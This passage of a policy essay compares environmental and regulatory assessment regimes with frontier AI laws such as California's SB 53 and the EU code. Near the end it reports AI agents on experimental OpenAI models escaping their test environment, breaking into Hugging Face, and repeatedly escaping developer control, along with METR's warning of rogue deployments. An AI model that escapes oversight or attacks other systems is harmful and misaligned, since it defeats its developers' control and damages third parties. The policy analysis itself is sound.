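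*Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor's study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, gives the best-known explanation of how this happens. Both agencies needed biologists and other environmental specialists to write the new statements. These specialists could not overrule the engineers, but they could warn that environmental groups would attack a weak plan and that a court might stop it. This gave the engineers a reason to listen while they were still drafting the plan. If Taylor was right that the specialists' influence depends on outside critics, the recent limits on NEPA lawsuits could weaken that influence even in projects that nobody would have taken to court.

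Officials occasionally credit NEPA when a project does not go ahead. In the early 1990s the US Department of Energy was planning an expensive new reactor to make tritium for nuclear weapons. The energy secretary, James Watkins, later told Congress "thank God for NEPA", because the NEPA review had delayed the choice of a technology that might have been wrong for the country. The end of the Cold War had also reduced the need for tritium, so the review was probably not the only reason the department held back. But without the delay, the department might have committed to the reactor before the need fell.

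### Whether regulatory analysis changes rules

Ellig examined the 130 major rules in the Mercatus Report Card and found that agencies often did not explain how regulatory impact analyses (RIAs) had affected their decisions. Only 29 rules had a reasonably thorough explanation of how any part of the analysis had affected a major decision, and Ellig classed 77 (59%) as having no explanation. For 71 rules, the agency neither showed that it had chosen the option with the greatest net benefits nor explained why it had chosen another.

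The 59% figure is probably too harsh, because some of the 77 rules it counts had a partial explanation. Ellig's text says these rules scored 0 or 1 out of 5, but the chart also includes scores of 2, which the project's scale defines as "some relevant discussion". The chart is almost certainly right, since the average of 2.3 for all 130 rules would otherwise be nearly impossible.

An agency may also use an analysis without admitting it. Ellig noted that opponents can challenge an analysis in court if the agency relies on it to justify a rule, so the agency has a reason not to disclose that it did. Some laws also limit what an agency may consider. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, even if it has estimated them. But agencies also have a reason to claim that they used their analysis, because it helps them get a rule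 through OIRA's review. The Mercatus Center found that agencies better explained how analysis affected their decisions when OIRA had more influence within the administration.

Defenders of regulatory analysis and OIRA's review usually reply with examples, the most famous being leaded petrol. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead, but the EPA's economists estimated that the benefits of removing nearly all of it would be several times the costs. In 1985 the agency cut the limit by about 90%. John Graham, who ran OIRA from 2001 to 2006, liked to cite food labels. In 2001 he publicly urged the Food and Drug Administration to finish a stalled rule on labelling trans fats, which contribute to heart disease, because the expected health benefits far exceeded the costs. The agency issued the rule in 2003.

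A more typical example of an assessment changing a decision is the Federal Aviation Administration's proposal that more airports adopt a formal safety management system. The agency certified that the rule would not significantly affect small organisations, but still asked about their costs. Many people replied that it would burden small airports. According to GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2025), the agency then did a full analysis and changed the final rule to cover fewer small airports.

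These examples show that analysis can change a rule, sometimes a very important one, but not how often it does, because its defenders chose the successes. Ellig's figures cover every major rule of a certain kind, but they are based only on what agencies wrote.

### What happens after the decision

NEPA doesn't require agencies to check their forecasts. The Council's 1978 regulations, since withdrawn, said only that agencies "may provide for monitoring" and should do so in important cases, and even then the aim was to make sure agencies carried out their decisions. Most participants in the Council's 1997 study thought agencies should monitor the actual effects of projects, to see whether mitigation worked and to test the predictions.

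In 2006 Reichgott proposed starting small, by comparing the forecasts for 20 large, completed transport projects with what had happened. The estimated cost was $100,000 to $249,000, less than a fifth of what the Department of Energy typically paid a contractor for one full statement. The proposal is now listed as "archived".

Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires federal agencies to review any rule that significantly affects a substantial number of small organisations within ten years of issuing it. Agencies must also announce each year which rules they are about to review, so that the public can comment.

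Agencies neglected this duty from the start. In 1992 the government's small business advocate asked at least 83 departments and agencies about their reviews, and 55 replied. Only 13 of them had published the plan the law required. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules*, agencies published notices in June 2004 that listed 416 planned actions that could trigger the act but only 35 upcoming reviews. The Department of Commerce listed 97 such actions and no reviews. Most of the 31 reviews listed that December had also been listed in June.

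The Congressional Research Service concluded that agencies were apparently reviewing less than 10% of the rules they should. The estimate is rough because it compares new rules with reviews of rules from about ten years earlier, and nobody keeps a list of which reviews are due. The American Action Forum, a think tank that wants fewer regulatory burdens, later found in *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews* that the EPA had listed 388 completed actions affecting small organisations since 1998 but had reviewed, or was reviewing, only 46 rules. This comparison is also rough, because many of the 388 actions may not have had a significant effect and the newest were not yet due for review.

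Agencies gave various reasons why they owed no review. Some said that the burden came from the law behind a rule, not from the rule itself. Others wondered whether amending a rule restarted the ten-year clock, which would let them avoid reviews forever by making small changes. Some said that a rule never needed a review if they had certified it as harmless at the outset. That would exempt most rules, since GAO found that agencies had certified 73% of the significant rules subject to the act in 2022 and 2023. The Department of Transportation read the same words differently and reviewed all its rules, because a rule's effects can change over ten years.

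Agencies faced little outside pressure to comply with section 610. The office that compiles the notices encouraged compliance but, according to GAO, did not check each entry against the law. Small businesses can sue over section 610, but the American Action Forum searched for such a case and found none. A business that dislikes a rule can more easily lobby against it than sue for a review that might leave the rule unchanged.

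GAO reported in 2007 that nine agencies had completed more than 1,300 reviews of their rules in six years, more often by choice than because a law required it. The voluntary reviews also led to changes more often. But agencies are likely to pick rules they already want to change, so this doesn't prove that voluntary reviews are better. Compulsory reviews are most needed for rules that have failed without attracting attention and that the agencies responsible would rather not revisit.

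Even full compliance with section 610 would do little to test forecasts. The law requires agencies to consider complaints, complexity, overlap with other rules and whether a rule is still necessary, but not to compare the rule's actual costs and benefits with the original estimates.

Follow-up can work when an operator's licence depends on it. Since 2004 the federal licences for three dams on the Columbia River in Washington State have required the public utilities that run them to measure what share of young salmon survive passing through each reservoir and dam. A utility that misses the 93% target must change the dam or how the dam is run. At Rock Island, one of the three, the utility met the target while spilling 20% of the river's spring flow past the turbines. It then tested a spill of 10%, found that enough fish still survived, and kept the lower figure, which saved it money by leaving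 more water for generating electricity.

The licences didn't solve the salmon's problems. Young fish from the Methow valley pass nine dams on their way to the sea, and if 93% survived at each, only about 52% would survive all nine. But the utilities know how their dams perform, and can use that knowledge when they design the next bypass.

Without such counts, an agency can repeat the same error in later assessments. Suppose it uses one formula to predict that bypass channels at ten dams will each cut salmon deaths to 4%, and the real figure is nearer 10%. Nobody notices, so the agency uses the formula again for the eleventh dam and can truthfully call it standard practice. Lawsuits may lead the agency to cover more topics in its assessments without making its predictions of salmon deaths more accurate.

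In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies use later reviews to check the accuracy of their forecasts and improve their methods. Better records of accuracy might also make assessments shorter, since Karkkainen attributed their padding to the fact that opponents can always contest a forecast. An agency that could show that its forecasts were accurate for eight of its last ten dams would need fewer pages to defend its forecast for the next one.

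Some participants in the Council on Environmental Quality's study wanted to approve projects sooner and correct them as results came in, but only where the damage was unlikely to be permanent. If a dam wipes out a salmon run, counting the fish afterwards is too late to save that run, though it could still change the plans for later dams.

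## What the laws on frontier AI require

Since 1 January 2026, a California law usually called SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a policy for assessing and controlling catastrophic risks. A developer breaks the law if it releases a model that its policy rules out as too dangerous. In this respect SB 53 is stricter than NEPA, which lets an agency approve a dam even if it predicts the loss of every salmon. But each developer writes its own policy, so it decides what to rule out. New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53, while the European Union has gone further towards specifying what a good assessment contains.

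### Which developers must comply

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The main duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Outsiders may struggle to find out how much computation a company used.

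The thresholds can still miss a dangerous model. A start-up with billions in investment but few sales could train a model above the computing threshold without having to publish anything about catastrophic risk. It would still have to report serious safety incidents to the state and publish basic details of each model it releases, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A model trained with less computation needs no report, however capable it is. California's legislators expected the definitions to become outdated, so by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. One factor it must consider is whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

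The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the act has no revenue test. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and a provider can argue that a model above it does not pose such a risk. Despite the lower threshold, the chairs who drafted the EU's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties for systemic-risk models, because the act's definition centres on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

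### What they must assess

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Ten separate incidents that each killed 40 people would not meet this definition. The definition also excludes harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere.

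A large developer must describe in its frontier AI framework how it approaches ten topics. These include setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, responding to incidents and protecting unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model). The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively internally.

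Describing an approach is a fairly light duty. For example, SB 53 requires the developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but does not require any particular outside test. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the state laws, calls this a "self-described policy commitment".

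The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes serious effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets out the details. Companies that sign this chapter must assess four risks for every covered model: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks.

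### What the public sees and what only officials see

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can include this in its usual system card. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

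The duty to publish this report begins only when outsiders get access to the model for ordinary use. If a company uses a model only internally, the public may learn nothing about its risks. The company must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. In New York and Illinois, a company needs state officials to agree before it can use a different schedule.

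These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must protect them, but SB 53 does not require it to review them or reply. The office must, however, review reports of critical safety incidents. Developers must file these reports within 15 days of discovering an incident, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm as the law defines it. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

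The EU code gives officials more information but may give the public less. A signatory must send its unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of adopting it. The signatory must also send the office a detailed report on each covered model, normally by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. It only has to publish summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

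### Rules that developers write for themselves

SB 53 mostly holds developers to their own promises. Suppose one company's framework promises six weeks of testing by outside biologists before each release, while a rival's promises "appropriate testing". Both then test a model for two weeks. The first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even though the public knows no more about the danger of the second company's model than about the first's. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a precise statement is easier to prove false. The law softens this by exempting good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, but a cautious lawyer still has much the same reason to prefer vague wording as the lawyer at the battery company.

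There is a serious case for letting companies write the rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, argues that detailed rules could lock in bad policy because AI changes so quickly, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. Developers also hold much of the technical expertise. The report therefore supports letting companies design their own practices and disclose their evidence, provided that government bodies can verify their claims. That condition is hard to meet because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to test a model.

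Companies can also change their promises. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose its framework forbids releasing any model that gives beginners substantial help with a biological weapon, and its newest model gives such help. The law appears to let the company relax the threshold, release the model the next day and publish the new framework weeks later. In the meantime, though, the company could not claim to be following the old framework, and the transparency report published at release would have to summarise the assessment of the model. Having to justify changes publicly, even after the fact, may also discourage some of them.

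The EU code limits this freedom by specifying what a framework must contain. Signatories must define levels of risk, mainly by measurable capabilities. They must also explain why they consider a risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for errors in their tests. They must use independent outside evaluators unless an exception applies, such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. If a risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria, the company must reduce it before releasing the model.

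Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Few other provisions in frontier AI rules explicitly require something close to an auditable prediction.

The European code is only somewhat stricter than California's law. European developers still choose their own risk levels, and the code often relies on words such as "appropriate" and "state of the art". But the AI Office can ask a signatory why its safety margin is so small, whereas California's Attorney General would struggle to bring a case against a company that had followed a weak framework, as long as the framework covered all ten topics.

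### Who can enforce the duties

None of these laws makes a developer wait for an official to approve its assessment. OIRA can hold up a draft rule, but an AI company can release its model on the day it publishes the report.

Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek penalties. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue. The total could be larger, because SB 53 does not define how to count violations. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, though they must also publish basic reports and report incidents.

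Nobody can sue under SB 53 the way the fishing association could sue over the dam. But employees who manage these risks can go to court if the company retaliates against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger or a violation.

The Commission has much stronger powers. Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed rules on some high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or August 2028, but enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI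 Act from August 2* (2026).

The Commission may not have enough staff to use these powers often. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is more than twice the staff of the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee, but the committee reviews impact assessments and does not have to test frontier models. The unit can get some help from outsiders, since the public and companies that build on the models can submit complaints and whistleblowers can report confidentially, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese news report on the start of enforcement.

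Signing the code is voluntary. By January 2026 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta had refused, and large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed either. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act. Under *Article 55*, it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, so the Commission may ask it more questions.

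### New York, Illinois and other laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The act uses the same thresholds as California's law and repeats most of its duties, but it requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). If the office uses that power well, it could make it harder for developers to comply by writing only in generalities.

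Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the New York office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists names, addresses and owners, so the system resembles company registration more than licensing.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first US law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Registration starts in 2027, and developers must have a framework and an annual audit from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and bars payment that depends on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents and must report on the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied. Michael Power's criticism of audits applies here, because an auditor could approve a company's paperwork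 without judging whether its model is safe. But an auditor could also catch a company that promised six weeks of testing and did two, which outsiders might never discover.

The table compares the four sets of rules. The EU column assumes that the company has signed the code.

| Part | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties also need revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue test |
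| Forecast | Catastrophic risks, using the developer's own thresholds | Same, with more detail in the framework | Same as California | Systemic risks, using the code's criteria |
| Review | No official approval | No approval; office can add reporting rules | No approval; annual compliance audit | No approval; AI Office receives full reports and can test models |
| Enforcement | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York | Commission; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and power to restrict models |
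| Effect on the decision | Developer must follow its own framework | Same | Same | No release while a risk fails the developer's criteria |
| Follow-up | Incident reports within 15 days; yearly framework review | Incident reports within 72 hours; yearly framework review | Same as New York, plus the audit | Incident reports within 2 to 15 days; monitoring and updated model reports |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computation to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The act's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

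California's law, SB 53, may soon change. OpenAI, which had opposed it, asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed other AI bills that autumn, including some on chatbots and independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). But in November Ziosi and co-authors still described SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own practices. On 7 December legislators introduced AB 1, which would tighten SB 53 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*).

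The federal government could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court, or Congress would have to act. Congress has not overridden the state rules on frontier AI, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year limit on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The federal review of new frontier models that President Trump set up in June 2026 is voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins.

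The California and New York laws already let each state accept equivalent federal incident reporting in place of its own. Illinois can accept a federal system in place of its whole act, but only if that system also requires independent audits.

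## How AI developers met those laws in their first year

AI developers did not neglect their new duties the way House committees neglected forecasting. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, before any law required them to. The doubts about SB 53's first year concern how little those frameworks commit the companies to and what happened when models caused trouble that the law did not cover.

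### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks shortly before SB 53 took effect. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, including whether the company has a senior executive in charge of risk. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

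The researchers also calculated that a hypothetical company copying the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median company | Company copying the best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

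A company can't easily call a commitment impractical if a competitor has already made it. The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can borrow those practices from other industries. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of a chief risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable meaning. Most had almost no process for finding dangers that nobody had listed yet. Instead of safeguards against losing control of a model, they typically described research they hoped to do. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors' models, which could lower standards across the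 industry at once.

These scores do not measure compliance with the law. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to ten topics, and a framework that scored 18% could do that. The benchmark is also demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accepted that a young industry might score low against practices that other industries had developed over decades. It comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped with the scoring. The scores cover written commitments, not conduct, so a company that tests far more than it promises got no credit for the extra testing. SB 53 may widen the gap between commitments and conduct by giving developers a reason to promise less than they do.

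### How the commitments changed

Companies can also revise their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies to find out whether a reader could learn what had changed from the company's own account, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, or how firmly it binds the company.

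Suppose a company's framework promises six weeks of testing by outside biologists before each release, and the next version promises outside testing "where appropriate". If the company announces that it has dropped the fixed period, readers know which protection was removed. If it announces only that it has "updated its approach to outside testing", readers know that the testing commitment changed but must compare the two versions to find out how. If it mentions only its new safety committee, readers have no reason to check whether the testing commitment changed.

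Companies published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes.

| What a reader could learn from the company's account | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What changed and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Which commitment or type of commitment changed, but not how | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Companies failed to identify 64% of the changes on Zhu's strict standard, which combines the last two rows, and 30% on the lenient standard, which uses only the last row. The strict standard is harsh because it counts a change as unidentified even when the company pointed readers to the right part of the document. The figures also depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. Counting changed sections instead of changed commitments lowers them to 49% and 20%.

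Some of the changes were important. One of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds had been substantially accelerating AI research, with twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The company removed the number and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models, but later kept only a clause that left outside evaluation to its discretion. It did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

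Zhu reports that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to about 48% when 173 new commitments are included, so companies were adding commitments while loosening many of the old ones. A looser commitment isn't always a worse policy, since a company may drop a test that turned out to be useless.

Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. By the strict standard, they failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would predict this, but Zhu did not infer any intent to hide changes. Employees who write a changelog may be most enthusiastic about the new parts.

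The study's main weakness is that a language model, Anthropic's Claude, did much of the coding. Claude produced the first classification of all 710 commitments. Zhu then checked 244 individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest, and later re-examined 249 for which repeat runs of the model had not matched the adjudicated codes. No other person coded the data. When two Claude models classified a sample of 50, they often drew the line between fully and partly announced changes differently. But their strict rates for that sample were 52% and 55%, against 58% with Zhu's codes, so another coder might move the headline figure by only a few points. All the coders followed Zhu's rules, though, and models from one company may make the same mistakes.

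Anthropic wrote 165 of the 392 changes, but excluding it hardly affects the strict rate, which is 66% for the other companies combined.

SB 53 doesn't seem to have made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions that companies finished before the law took effect and 67% for the five finished afterwards. Eight revisions are far too few to show the law's effect. The higher rate is also not evidence of lawbreaking, because a company can meet California's duty to justify material changes with a general explanation that doesn't list each altered promise.

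Zhu found no explanation for four of xAI's revisions to its framework, including one that made 44 material changes between the December 2025 and June 2026 versions. If xAI was a large developer under SB 53 and this was the framework the law required, it should normally have published a justification for those changes. Zhu did not allege a violation, and the law does not define a "material" modification of a framework.

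Anthropic provides the best example of open revision. For five of its seven revisions it published a redline, a copy of the framework that marks every change to the text. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the company's prose summaries fully identified only three. Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, which made 86 material changes, and on the strict standard it failed to identify 58 of them. It has also withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers can't check its published list of changes to that document against the earlier text.

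### Disputes over OpenAI's own rules

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating triggered a promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to apply special safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and so had broken SB 53.

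Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on substitute tests and its own experts' opinions, it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it.

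OpenAI may have been right about what it had originally meant. But it published the clarification in the system card released with the model, so outsiders could not have known beforehand which rule it would apply. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous.

US agencies had similar freedom to decide whether a rule had "sufficient" federalism implications. OpenAI had more, because it had also written the words it was interpreting. A court might reject a developer's reading, but the Attorney General would have to bring a case first, and the Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

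The Midas Project's next complaint, in September, depended less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its new legal duties. The framework requires OpenAI to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and then place the model in one of three tiers for each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, the major releases since May.

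OpenAI again replied that it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. This defence is reasonable where the two frameworks overlap, as they do on cyber risk, for which OpenAI had given Astra its highest rating. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework does not assess loss of control, so there was no obvious substitute for that assessment.

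OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. If so, it did the analysis it promised, and the remaining question is whether it disclosed enough. Outsiders can't tell whether it assigned the tiers, much as researchers in New York couldn't tell which employers were exempt from the hiring law.

Both complaints came from one group and concerned one company, so they can't show how often developers break their promises. Successes are even harder to count, since a company that held back a dangerous model because of its framework would not necessarily tell anyone.

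### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models left the environment where the company was testing them and reached the open internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

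This was close to what people had feared when they worried about losing control of AI. Yet *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded it did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which a break-in at another company's computers usually does not cause. A model deceiving its developer is reportable only if it also materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report either, because it had not released the models.

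Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Newsom for vetoing his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. Whether or not SB 1047 would have worked better, the incident exposed a weakness in SB 53's trigger, because these models did their damage before any release.

OpenAI disclosed the incident without a legal duty to do so, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. The companies deserve some credit, as the public might otherwise have learned much less. But because the disclosures were voluntary, each company could choose how much to reveal.

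In August, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. As Constantin reported, it wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It proposed defining such incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but perhaps not agents taking over only the developer's own systems, which the Attorney General alleges has also happened at OpenAI. OpenAI separately proposed stronger protections for developers' internal controls, though. In November, Ziosi and co-authors also concluded that California needed to ensure the government received enough information about serious incidents.

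### Lawsuits under older laws

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and in late September served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Other states also questioned OpenAI, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15.

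Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53, which the introduction does not mention. SB 53 could still play a role, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state base a claim on a business's violation of another law. But the state framed its biggest case against an AI developer around general duties that apply to any business.

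The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment after removing safeguards used in its public products. In the weeks before the attack, according to the complaint, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions and breaking its own internal policies. These last two accusations resemble what SB 53 forbids most clearly, which is making false statements about catastrophic risk and departing from a published framework. The state may have preferred the older laws because they don't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of a catastrophe.

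The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Without the details, nobody outside OpenAI can judge how many of the incidents were serious.

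The state still has to prove these allegations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also promised to keep working with the Attorney General. Its reply is somewhat persuasive, since other developers have reported similar incidents, but it does not address the more specific accusation that OpenAI missed the warning signs.

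Four days earlier, a group of advocacy organisations had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. SB 53 gives them no right to sue, so they too relied on the Unfair Competition Law. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they want a court to halt further development. Their case is far more ambitious than the state's and probably harder to win.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings as evidence that they know their products are dangerous. It cites a passage in which Anthropic told potential investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The battery company's lawyer feared that a frank risk statement would be used this way. If such suits succeed, developers' lawyers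 will have another reason to prefer vague statements.

The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that agents had left test environments and broken into other systems. The Commission has stronger powers than California but may face a similar gap in its law, because some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October.

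### What outside reviewers saw at Anthropic

Developers send California confidential summaries of internal risks, so the public can't compare what companies tell officials with what they publish. The closest substitute is the work of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Several developers have shown its staff internal evidence, though SB 53 does not require them to.

In spring 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. OpenAI's agents did something fairly similar in July, so METR's warning was roughly right, but it did not prevent their break-in.

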